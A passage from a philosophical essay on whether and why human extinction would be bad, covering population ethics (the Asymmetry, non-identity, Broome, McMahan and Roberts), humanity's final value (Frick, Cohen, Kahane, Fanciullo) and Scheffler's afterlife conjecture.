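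Torres also thinks that dying out could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If everyone knew that it was, they would lose that comfort and might feel hopelessness and panic on top of their other suffering. Mary Shelley described something like this in her novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator, Lionel Verney, is the desperately lonely sole survivor of a plague. Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew the end was coming would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Even Benatar, who thinks having children is wrong, suggests that the last people's lives could be so bad that it might be justifiable to create a few more people and let the population shrink in stages.

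This extra suffering could in principle lead an equivalence theorist to agree with Parfit about the two wars. Let *E* be the suffering people feel because they know humanity is ending, beyond what they would feel in a disaster with survivors. The difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is then 0.01*Nd* + *E*, which exceeds the difference between peace and the 99% war only if *E* is greater than 0.98*Nd*. The despair would have to be about as bad as nearly all the deaths combined. In a war that killed everyone within hours, few people would know that no one else would survive. A slow extinction would leave more time for despair, but it is still hard to believe that despair would be as bad as billions of violent deaths.

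### Neutrality and the asymmetry

Most equivalence theorists rely on the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. People often combine it with a view about procreation called the Asymmetry. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2024) states this as the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. For example, a couple has a strong reason not to have a child whose lifetime well-being would be −50, but may choose either way if it would be +50.

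McMahan thinks most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept the Asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* discusses some evidence against this, a survey in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one.

Neutrality seems to fit how governments make decisions. The philosopher John Broome observes that when officials estimate the benefits of safer roads, they count the people saved but ignore the well-being of their future descendants. Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, suggest that officials ignore the descendants because nobody can say much about them. Officials do consider a policy's effects on people not yet born when those effects are predictable, as they are with genetic screening.

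### The non-identity problem

Parfit used three imaginary women to test the principle that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die of a disease at 40 unless a painless treatment is used, in which case the child will live to 80. Any child Sarah has will die at 40, though its life will probably be well worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will die at 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80.

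Ruth should take the treatment, since refusing it would be much worse for her child. Most people also think that it is permissible for Sarah to have a child, and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare does not wait, her child who dies at 40 has no complaint, because that child would never have existed if she had waited, and the 40 extra years would have gone to someone else. Clare has treated her child exactly as Sarah treated hers. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, because different choices lead to different people.

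Parfit's example of a policy that uses up resources raises the same problem on a larger scale. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, the policy's effects on distant generations are not bad.

Equivalence theorists can concede the point and keep most of their view. They can say that if a given number of people are going to exist, it is better for them to be people with good lives. On this view, Clare should wait, and people should use resources more carefully. This does not imply that it is better for more people to exist. Parfit treated the question of how many people should exist as separate and harder, and noted that some people who have thought about it are undecided.

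Finneron-Burns has another answer, which fits her contractualism. She thinks an objection can belong to a standpoint, such as living downstream of a leaking waste dump, whoever turns out to occupy it. People can therefore reject a reckless policy on behalf of its future victims without knowing who they will be. But on her view a standpoint can't include an interest in existing, so nobody can object to never having been created.

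### Broome's greediness objection

Adding a happy person cannot be neutral in the obvious sense, that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without. Suppose Clare could also choose to have no child. If adding a happy person were neutral in this sense, having the child who lives to 40 would be exactly as good as having no child, and so would having the child who lives to 80. The two children would then be equally good choices, and Clare would have no reason to wait. *Extinction risk and population ethics* (Greaves 2016) considers the alternative that the worlds with and without the extra person are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

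Broome objects that this second kind of neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out things that are plainly bad. The problem is especially serious for an equivalence view. In the following example, a year of life is equally good for everyone, and the two outcomes with future people contain the same 800 billion of them.

| Outcome | 8 billion living people | 800 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
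| Survival | 80 years each | 60 years each |
| Extinction | 40 years each | None |
| Costly survival | 40 years each | 110 years each |

Costly survival is better than ordinary survival, since 800 billion people gain 50 years each and only eight billion lose 40. Costly survival differs from extinction only in having additional happy people, so if adding happy people is neutral, costly survival is not better than extinction. In that case ordinary survival is not better than extinction either, because if it were, costly survival would be too.

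Yet in this example extinction halves the life of everyone alive. Equivalence theorists wanted to say that extinction is terrible because of what it does to the living, but they can't say so here because they are neutral about the unborn.

One way to avoid this problem is to make the ranking of outcomes depend on which outcomes are available. If nobody can bring about the third outcome, it should not affect how we compare the other two, and extinction is worse than survival because the living lose 40 years each. But then the comparison between survival and extinction might change if a third option became available, and many philosophers think it should not.

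Another approach follows Narveson's comparison with promises. Johann Frick, who defended the Asymmetry in his Harvard thesis, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, argues that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing, just as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them. The early deaths are then a reason against extinction, and the happiness of people who never exist cannot cancel it. This is a plausible account of what we ought to do, but it is less clear that it gives the complete ranking of outcomes that Broome asked for. Finneron-Burns can avoid the objection more easily, because she is not trying to rank outcomes.

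### Can possible people have a claim?

Finneron-Burns relies on contractualism, but Beard and Kaczmarek argue that nothing in that theory prevents people who might never exist from having claims against us.

If never existing were as bad as living a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person, everyone we fail to create would have a complaint. And since almost anything we do affects who will be born, almost any principle could be rejected by some possible people. Finneron-Burns points out that even everyday activities would then be wrong.

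Beard and Kaczmarek borrow an idea from Parfit's last paper, that a good life is good *for* the person who has it even though it is not *better for* them than never existing. Under Parfit's Wide Person-Affecting Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. By that standard, a moral principle that lets us end humanity denies a benefit to people who would have been glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek ask why those people could not reject that moral principle for this reason.

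They think Finneron-Burns wrongly treats avoiding burdens as people's only interest. They also suspect she would accept that a miserable child could object to having been created. If so, she already accepts that a person can have a complaint about being brought into existence, and whether they do depends on the kind of life they would have.

Finneron-Burns could naturally reply that a miserable child exists and suffers, so we owe the child an answer, whereas if we decline to create a happy child, there is no one to whom we owe one. Beard and Kaczmarek think it begs the question to insist that only burdens matter, but it also begs the question to insist that failing to confer a benefit matters when nobody has missed out on it. They admit that their arguments would not force a contractualist to change their mind. They call Finneron-Burns's position legitimate but conclude that it needs further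 justification.

Even if they are right, the result need not be anything like the loss Bostrom calculated. They allow that the claims of possible people may be weaker than those of existing people, even when the benefit is very large. Scanlon also assesses each individual's reasons for rejecting a principle separately. Ten thousand trillion possible people would each have a separate, quite weak complaint. A contractualist who refused to add these complaints together might still give priority to one living person's pain.

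### Ord's objections

Ord (2020) argues in Appendix B of *The Precipice* that person-affecting views often have counterintuitive implications, particularly about lives with negative well-being. For example, if nobody is ever happier for having been born, as Narveson's principle holds, it seems that nobody is ever more miserable for having been born either, and there would be nothing bad about creating a child who will live in agony. Person-affecting theorists can avoid this by accepting the Asymmetry, but then they have to explain why misery should count when happiness doesn't.

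Ord also thinks the dispute has little effect on what we should do. A catastrophe might leave people alive in a civilisation that never recovers. Preventing that is immensely important on all but the most implausible theories, because such a collapse would harm people who will exist. Most threats of extinction also threaten collapse, so nearly everyone has reason to guard against them.

In *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Michael Aird agrees with Ord's priorities but finds this argument weak. For a person-affecting theorist, the harm of a collapse is how much worse the survivors' descendants live than they might have, which is far smaller than the loss of a future in which humanity settles space. If those descendants have lives worth living, someone who accepts the Asymmetry might see no harm at all. A collapsed civilisation might also recover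 or die out within a few thousand years, which would make a permanent collapse much less likely than Ord suggests. Aird thinks these points could be enough to make other causes, such as animal welfare, a higher priority.

A different argument applies to people who are unsure which theory is right. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that someone who maximises expected moral value will increasingly side with the total view as the number of lives at stake grows, even if they think it is probably false. A person who is 99% sure of an equivalence view and gives the total view a 1% chance would count 10¹⁶ lost lives as 10¹⁴, which is over 12,000 times the number of people now alive. This assumes that we can measure value under the two theories on a common scale. It also means that nearly everything is decided by a theory the person may regard as almost certainly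 wrong, which resembles the fanaticism people object to when probabilities are tiny.

### McMahan and Roberts

McMahan believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes because of the people who would never live. In a 2024 paper on extinction and procreation, he used the philosopher Jonathan Glover's case of an infertility pill like Da Silva's. He argued that if taking the pill would be bad, it must be because of the people who could have had good lives. He thought those people matter for their own sakes, not merely as additions to a total.

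In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), a reply to McMahan given at an Oxford conference, Melinda Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter morally and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. Unlike him, she also thinks a happy life is better for a person than never existing. But she does not think it follows that extinction is bad, because a person can matter morally even if some of their losses do not.

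Roberts proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. If a car hits a child, the loss counts because the child exists and is worse off. The loss of never being conceived does not count, even if the child would have been happy, because the child does not exist in the outcome where that loss occurs. On this view, humanity's survival is not in itself better than its extinction, so long as extinction leaves nobody who exists worse off.

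McMahan argues that just as a miserable child's suffering is a reason not to create the child, a happy child's happiness should be a reason to create it. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where things go badly for it, whereas the happy child does not exist in the world where it misses out. Under her principle, this difference matters. Her reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it would not persuade someone who already doubted the principle.

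His other argument is harder to answer. Suppose we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. Most would have good lives, but a much smaller number would have bad ones. If the bad lives count against populating the planet and the good lives don't count in favour, it seems we must leave it empty. Any realistic human future will also contain some terrible lives, so the same reasoning would favour extinction.

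Roberts responds that populating the planet is permissible because it is a good bet for each possible person. A parent may take a small risk of disaster for a child who will probably benefit enormously, and the same reasoning applies to each person who might live on the planet. This argument doesn't require one person's happiness to make up for another's misery.

But Roberts accepts that the populated planet, with its miserable minority, would be a worse outcome than the empty one. If we apply her reasoning to the childless world, a future with even a few miserable lives is worse than peaceful extinction, provided people now alive fare equally well in both. Continuing the human race would still be permissible, but this ranking is pro-extinctionist and makes *L* negative. An equivalence theorist who accepts the Asymmetry has to explain how *L* can remain at zero. Mogensen has argued that the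 Asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, so it may not lead to pro-extinctionism either.

McMahan's own solution is to weaken the Asymmetry. He thinks we have a reason to create happy people, but it is weaker than our reason to give an equal benefit to someone who already exists, and weaker still than our reason not to create a miserable person. He admits that this has awkward results. Most people feel more strongly that we should create a happier child instead of a less happy one than that we should create a happy child at all. McMahan cannot see how this intuition could be right, since having the less happy child is surely no worse than having none.

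He also acknowledges a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction may be weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create happy people is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

The dilemma is less severe if weak reasons add up. Suppose that the reason to create a happy life is a thousandth as strong as the reason to save one. A couple's wish not to have a child could easily outweigh it. But with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the reasons together would be as strong as the reason to save 10¹³ people, more than 1,000 times the number now alive. Roberts would object to adding the reasons together. She thinks that bringing 20 happy kittens into existence would not make it all right to leave one kitten to suffer, and that raising the number would not help.

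### What voluntary childlessness settles

The Center for Reducing Suffering uses a version of the case in which everyone freely stops having children and nobody's wishes are frustrated, so it involves no ordinary harm. Anyone who still thinks this outcome is worse than survival has to give up the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it. Those who see nothing bad in it can hold that the lost future is the worst part of a nuclear war only if they can point to a relevant difference between the futures lost in the two cases.

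The case is less useful for deciding between theories that agree the outcome is bad. A person might think it bad because of the happiness that future people would have had, or because, as Frick holds, humanity has a value of its own. The case also doesn't show how large the loss would be.

*Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) argues that some kinds of extinction are permissible, with particular attention to extinction that happens because people stop reproducing. Someone who thinks extinction involves a further loss beyond suffering and death could agree and still think the outcome bad.

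## Does humanity have value apart from the happiness of its members?

Some philosophers think humanity is valuable for its own sake, so its extinction would be a loss even if nothing is worse when a happy person is never born. Most people would feel differently about a fire that destroyed Vermeer's paintings than about the paintings he never made, and these philosophers think extinction would be like the fire.

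### Frick's two arguments

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is the argument from additional lives, which says that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal, and that extinction would make that number far smaller than it could be.

Frick rejects this argument. People who are neutral about creating happy people will already doubt its premise, but he also thinks it gets wrong what we want when we want humanity to survive. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, explains the point by comparing two futures. In one, 100 billion people live happily at the same time for a century, and then humanity dies out. In the other, ten million people at a time live equally happily for a million years. With lifespans of 100 years, both futures contain 100 billion lives, so the argument from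 additional lives gives no reason to prefer the longer one. Frick thinks there is such a reason, because we should want humanity to last but need not want more people at any one time.

His own argument has three steps:

1. Humanity has a unique set of capacities, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history.
2. These capacities make humanity valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures are.
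3. Anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives.

The argument does not favour a larger population, because cherishing, protecting or savouring something does not commit a person to wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to last without wanting anyone to build a second one.

But humans die, so Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is less like a sphinx than a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. She argues that if "humanity" just means all the humans there are, Frick's principle allows extinction, because respecting the value of humans does not require us to make more of them. If humanity is something greater than individual humans, Frick has to explain what it is and how it can continue. He could reply that valuing humanity is like valuing a forest, which gives us reason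 to plant enough trees to keep it going, but no reason to make it bigger. That reply leaves open how many people it takes to make up humanity.

Broome's greediness objection is also a problem for people who combine final value with neutrality. Suppose humanity's survival preserves something of final value and also adds 10¹⁶ happy people. Mogensen argues that if adding happy people makes two outcomes incomparable, they can remain incomparable even when one of them also preserves something of final value, so survival will not be better overall. Frick's idea that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing may also help here, though it may still not give a complete ranking of outcomes.

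### Cohen's conservatism

The third step of Frick's argument resembles a view that the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended in *Rescuing conservatism*, which favours a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought that a museum that happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

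Cohen distinguished between valuing something as the particular thing it is and valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. People could value humanity in both ways. If a wiser and happier species could take our place, the exchange would be better on the total view, other things being equal. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, which gives us a reason to refuse, though a large enough gain might still outweigh that reason.

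Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases without any such bias. An old statue may have final value partly because of its history, which a new statue would lack. Similarly, a new species would lack humanity's past, so replacing us would lose something even if its members were happier.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just about the amount of value they contain. He doubts that we therefore always have reason to preserve them. Nobody needs to make a sandcastle or a chalk drawing last forever, and we need not regret it when a pleasant sensation gives way to a more pleasant one.

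Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and would benefit from being preserved. A person can benefit from living longer, and a friendship from continuing, but a conversation may gain nothing from going on past its natural end. To apply this principle to humanity, we would have to believe that things can go well or badly for humanity itself, as well as for individual people, and that a longer existence would be good for it.

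If humanity is valuable for its achievements, a longer existence might not be better. Mogensen thinks it is more plausible to average the excellence of achievements than to add it up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. By similar reasoning, if future generations fell below the standard of earlier ones, a shorter human history would be better, even if those later generations were comfortable and content. Parfit's idealists, by contrast, expected the highest achievements to come in the future.

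Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves this kind of protection. Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and humans are capable of profound evil. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". People who want to conserve species and ecosystems have another reason for doubt, because humans are destroying so many of them. Mogensen cites research suggesting that human activity could cause losses comparable to the five great mass extinctions within as little as 300 years.

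Frick could reply that the capacity for moral thought is valuable even though people often fail to use it. That seems right, but it does not show that humanity is valuable on the whole, which Cohen's principle requires.

### Keeping moral agents in the world

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based the case for human survival on moral agency. *The Foundation of the Imperative of Responsibility in Hans Jonas* (Toya, 2021) describes how, in his 1979 book, Jonas warned of the dangers of technological civilisation and tried to establish a responsibility to future generations.

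Jonas thought that ordinary ideas of rights and reciprocity could not explain this responsibility, because people who do not exist have no rights and can do nothing for us in return. He began instead with the fact that some beings are capable of responsibility. If they all disappeared, no responsibility would be left in the world. Jonas held that being responsible therefore includes an obligation to make sure that responsible beings, and so people, exist in the future.

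It is not obvious why the obligation follows. As with Narveson's promises, a person might have to act responsibly while responsible beings exist, without having to ensure that they always exist. Jonas needs a further premise, that the existence of responsible beings is good. He looked for this premise in metaphysics. *Responsibility* (Chernilo 2017) identifies "being" and "nature" as Jonas's primary philosophical concerns. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation about Jonas, concludes that his argument is ultimately untenable, though some of its problems may be surmountable.

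Ord gives a more practical reason to value moral agency. Humans are the only beings we know of that can examine the world and decide to do what is best, so if we disappear, nobody will be left to make the world more just. This reason holds even if moral agency has no final value, because moral agents can help other beings, including animals. But it depends on people using their moral capacities well, and those who condemn our treatment of animals may doubt that we do.

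### Cosmic significance

If the Earth is the only place with intelligent life, human extinction may seem even worse. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that we might be immensely significant on a cosmic scale, despite the size of the universe. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, sets out the argument in detail. In outline:

1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total value there, compared with other things.
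2. If only one thing in the universe has value for its own sake, it makes the greatest possible difference to the value of the universe.
3. Life on Earth has such value.
4. Therefore, if nothing beyond the Earth has such value, life on Earth is as important on the cosmic scale as anything can be.

To apply the conclusion to humanity, Kahane adds the common assumption that humans and their achievements are much more valuable than other sentient life on Earth.

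Some critics object that we cannot be cosmically important because we have almost no effect on anything beyond our planet. Kahane asks us to imagine a device that could change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Using it would have enormous effects but would not make our lives more important, because nothing would be better or worse as a result.

His argument depends heavily on what else exists. Strictly, it requires that nothing of value exists beyond the Earth, not even animals that can feel but not reason. Kahane (2016), in *Anybody Out There?*, allows that we would still matter on the cosmic scale if we were one of a few intelligent species. But if the universe is full of intelligent life, our disappearance would be "no more than a sad footnote".

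One reader objected that we could never discover that we are alone, because nobody can search the whole universe. But Kahane's conclusion is conditional on our being alone, and a reasonable chance that we are would be enough to make us take it seriously. Another reader doubted whether aliens should affect our importance if they are too far away for us ever to affect each other. If such distant aliens don't affect our importance, Kahane's conclusion would apply as long as we were alone in the part of the universe we could reach or detect.

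It is less clear that being alone in the universe would make our extinction worse. On the total view, the loss would be equally large whether we were alone or one of 1,000 equally valuable civilisations, even though our extinction would destroy all the value in the universe in the first case and only a thousandth of it in the second. Being alone would make the loss larger only if value does not simply add up, for example because it matters that someone, somewhere, can understand the universe.

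Kahane also allows that something can be important because it is bad. A pessimist who thinks that life on Earth contains more misery than happiness could accept his argument and conclude that ending that life would be the most important improvement possible. Cosmic significance makes humanity's fate more important, but we need another argument to show that humanity should survive.

### Fanciullo's objection

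In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against all views on which humanity's continued existence has value beyond the well-being of future people. He thinks these views are initially attractive, but that nobody can plausibly say how much the additional value is worth when it conflicts with well-being. He prefers the "welfare aggregation view", on which only the number and quality of future lives matter.

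He compares peaceful extinction, in which people stop having children, with three futures in which people continue to be born indefinitely. In future A, everyone's life is miserable, with no chance of improvement. In C, every life falls just short of being worth living, and in D, every life is just barely worth living.

Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than A. He expects defenders of additional value to agree, and to say that extinction is better than C but worse than D. He then imagines moving from D to C by making one life at a time slightly worse, until none is worth living. At some point, survival must stop being better than extinction.

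His futures contain indefinitely many people, but the problem is easier to see with 1,000. Suppose a life barely worth living has a value of +1, a life barely not worth living has a value of −1, and humanity's continued existence adds a value of *h*.

| Future | Lives at +1 | Lives at −1 | Total well-being | Survival is better than extinction if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | *h* is zero or more |
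| Evenly balanced | 500 | 500 | 0 | *h* is more than 0 |
| Barely negative | 499 | 501 | −2 | *h* is more than 2 |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | *h* is more than 1,000 |

Suppose first that survival is not better than extinction in the barely negative future. Then *h* is at most 2, which is the difference between one life barely worth living and one barely not worth living. Fanciullo finds it hard to see why anyone would bother to defend a final value this small. Such a value would affect the choice between survival and extinction only when the good and bad lives were almost exactly balanced.

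If survival is better in the barely negative future, *h* is more than 2. It must also be less than 1,000, since extinction is better than C. But there seems to be no principled reason to choose 10, 300 or any other number in between.

A defender might say that survival and extinction are sometimes only imprecisely equal. Einstein may have been neither a greater nor a lesser genius than Bach, and one more good paper would not have made him the greater. Similarly, a slightly negative future might be neither better nor worse than extinction, even after a small change in well-being. Fanciullo replies that we still have to say where survival becomes definitely worse. The only principled place he can find is C, where no life is worth living. He finds this implausible because if C is worse than extinction, making one life out of an enormous number slightly better should not change that.

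Denying that C is worse than extinction doesn't help either. As long as some future is worse than extinction, Fanciullo can use it in place of C and repeat the argument.

Defenders can answer that the right value of *h* may exist even if we cannot identify it. Fanciullo concedes this and says he has not shown that their views are false, but he thinks we should be suspicious of those views when a simpler one is available.

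They can also argue that the same difficulty arises whenever we compare different kinds of value. Few people could say exactly how many pleasant afternoons would make up for an hour of torture, but that doesn't mean only one of the two matters. Fanciullo's preferred view gives simple answers because it assumes we already know how good each life is and where lives stop being worth living. Defenders of additional value may need a rough boundary, but it isn't clear why they need a more exact one than everyone else.

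Another answer is that humanity has final value only when people's lives go well enough. Fanciullo thinks this condition makes the value almost irrelevant, because the value would rarely affect the choice between survival and extinction. But it could still affect the choice between two good futures. Suppose a short future contains 1,000 units of well-being and a longer one contains 900. If lasting longer adds 200 units of value, we should choose the longer future, even if that value would disappear in a world full of misery.

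The simpler view has problems too. It implies that 100 billion people living at once for a century would be just as good as the same number of equally happy lives spread over a million years. It also counts each additional happy life as an improvement, which Frick's neutral readers deny. Fanciullo's objection is therefore more persuasive to people who already accept the total view than to those Frick is trying to convince.

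### What is humanity?

Before we can say whether humanity has final value, we need to know what would count as its survival. Biologically, humanity survives as long as any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Finneron-Burns describes several cases in which that would not satisfy most people who want to prevent extinction:

- A catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population.
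- A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that nobody can use complex language, make art or do science.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

Frick imagines a case in which each generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the people who came before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

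These cases suggest that people value human abilities, culture and flourishing more than the species as such. But if those were all that mattered, other beings that had them could continue humanity without us, and some philosophers would include machines with the right capacities among those beings. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests that it may matter to us that humans are the ones who reason, create culture and flourish, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

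Her definition implies that humanity has ended in all three of her cases, which is hard to accept in the third. If a cruel world government fell after a century and people began to flourish again, it would be odd to say that humanity had gone extinct and then returned. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but lost much of its value for a time. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick's remarks about flourishing could be read either way.

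A defender's answer to Fanciullo depends on this choice. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, future C contains no humanity, so there is no final value to weigh against the bad lives. If flourishing only gives humanity its value, the defender has to explain how quickly that value declines as people's lives get worse. Both answers need a boundary, but neither requires a precise exchange rate between final value and happiness.

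### A small but lasting humanity

Frick's view and the total view can lead to very different priorities. On the total view, a future with ten million people alive at a time would be far worse than one with billions of equally happy people on Earth, or many more across the galaxy. On Frick's view, the smaller population might preserve everything that gives humanity its final value, provided that it kept its culture and its members flourished. That value would give us reason to help humanity last, but no reason to fill the galaxy with people.

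His view also gives a different explanation of why the last deaths in Parfit's 100% war might matter so much. Even if fertility stayed so low that the 99% war prevented almost all future lives, the 80 million survivors could still carry on human language, science and art, so killing them too would destroy humanity's final value.

To justify Parfit's ranking on its own, humanity's final value would have to outweigh 98% of the deaths. Frick's argument doesn't show that it is that large, so a person could accept the argument and still think the deaths are the worst part of extinction.

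Frick's view also avoids McMahan's worry that many couples would have a duty to have children. With eight billion people alive, one couple's decision makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Frick's reason would apply to such decisions only if the population fell so low that humanity was in danger of dying out.

If humanity is distinct from its individual members, what is good for it may be bad for them. Finneron-Burns gives the example of cutting carbon emissions to reduce the risk of extinction. If the cuts had to be severe enough, people might suffer so that the species could last longer. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could ever justify that.

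## What would the living and the dead lose if humanity ended?

A medical researcher spends fifty years working towards a cure for cancer and dies peacefully at 90. A month later an asteroid destroys the Earth. She didn't suffer or die early, and she never learned about the asteroid, but her work will now never cure anyone. If this is a loss to her, extinction can take something from the living and the dead besides happiness and years of life. Someone could believe this and still be neutral about whether more happy people are born.

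### Scheffler's two scenarios

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012), who does not believe in life after death, uses the title word to mean the lives that other people go on living after we die. In his doomsday scenario, you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy the Earth. He thinks most people would be dismayed, and few would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it. He also thinks few would weigh the end of friendship and joy against the end of torture and oppression to decide whether the asteroid was good news on balance.

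Some of that dismay would be for loved ones who would die early. To exclude this grief, Scheffler borrows the infertility scenario of P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over 25 years. Everyone can still live out a normal lifespan, but James's characters sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

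Cancer research would be less worthwhile because a cure may be generations away and would mostly help people not yet born. Novelists would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. Scheffler is less sure that reading a novel or eating a good meal would lose value, but he suggests that our idea of a good life may assume a place in a continuing human history.

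He connects this to what valuing something involves. People who value a thing are pleased or upset by how it fares, and see reasons to act for its sake. They also normally want it to last. Since death will stop them looking after what they value, they make wills, join traditions and rely on other people to carry on. Extinction would defeat all these strategies.

Everyone now alive will be dead in a little over a century, and world leaders don't treat this as an emergency. In the infertility scenario, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody comes after them. If we would find that catastrophic, Scheffler argues, then in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He means mainly that our sense that things matter depends on those strangers, and he does not claim that we usually do more for them than for ourselves.

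### Would people really lose heart?

The conjecture is a prediction about human psychology, and nobody can test it directly. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (2017), Kang, Blackburn and colleagues studied a substitute, an 11-week trial of the online fantasy game ArcheAge. When the trial ended, the company deleted every character and possession. Their data covered about 275 million actions by 81,174 players.

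As the end of the trial approached, players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters. They sent each other more messages and formed more groups, and their conversations became slightly more cheerful. Murder, defined in the game as killing a character of one's own race, became more common relative to permitted killing in roughly the last third of the trial. But only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks, and players who had quit early were more prone to such behaviour than those who stayed to the end.

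The drop in quests fits Scheffler's prediction about long-term projects, and the extra messages fit his view that friendship would keep much of its importance. The players did not show the general despair of James's novel. This is weak evidence either way, since they had real lives to return to. Their characters also vanished along with everyone else's, so we cannot tell from the data whether they gave up on quests because they would have no successors or because they would lose their own progress.

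Scheffler considers two simpler explanations for the despair he predicts. People might despair because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue, or because they would have nobody to look after them in old age. He doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel any better. He thinks the end of humanity would still seem catastrophic if robots could nurse the last people in comfort. Both replies are guesses, but the second is hard to dismiss because many childless people care about what happens after their deaths, whoever looks after them.

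### Would they be right to?

If people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler distinguishes the claim that we would care less about our activities from the claims that the activities would be less valuable and that we would be justified in caring less. His conjecture directly supports only the first claim, but he thinks it also shows that most of us tacitly accept the other two. For example, we would not expect our work to become worthwhile again if a drug made us falsely believe in future generations.

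The claim about value matters more for comparing theories of extinction. An equivalence theorist can count despair as a kind of suffering, as Torres does with the anguish of a last generation. But if the researcher's work is worth less because nobody will ever use it, she loses something even when extinction comes without warning and she never despairs.

Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, accepts that such long-term work would lose much of its value, but thinks most people spend their lives on projects meant for people who already exist. In one of his cases, an artist, Alice, is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still admire the sculpture in the same way, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to believe it was worth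 less. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise suggests that the two scenarios might leave much value and meaning intact.

Timmerman adds that people could replace the projects they lost. He imagines a family who have studied art for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they go. They spend the holiday on bicycle tours and in gardens, and enjoy it more than they would have enjoyed the Louvre. They are right to be sorry about the Louvre, but their holiday was no worse. In the same way, he argues, people could reasonably lament the lack of future generations even if their own lives went just as well without them.

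Alice's case shows that some activities keep their value without successors. Scheffler can accept this, since he himself makes exceptions for relief from severe pain and for close relationships. Also, only people with enough time left can take up a substitute. A 30-year-old doctor could move from research to caring for the sick, but nothing can replace the life's work of a researcher who has already died.

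A harder problem for Scheffler is that humanity will end eventually. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler says we do not need humanity to be immortal, only to last for a long and indefinite time after we die. He isn't sure we have a reason for this, and suspects we don't know how to think about such enormous periods.

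That may explain how people feel, but the claim about value needs a better answer. If a generation's activities were worthwhile only if the next generation's were too, the last generation's would be worthless, and so would the previous generation's, and so on back to ours. So some activities must be worthwhile whether or not anyone comes afterwards, and the others must need only a limited future. A cure for cancer, for example, needs a few centuries of patients to be a triumph, rather than a billion years of them.

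### A shared project

The American philosopher Robert Adams, discussing Parfit's work in 1989, proposed basing our concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping projects. He thought we owe this project some loyalty. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, artistic and cultural traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams compared it to an individual life, whose overall shape matters to us as well as the quality of each moment.

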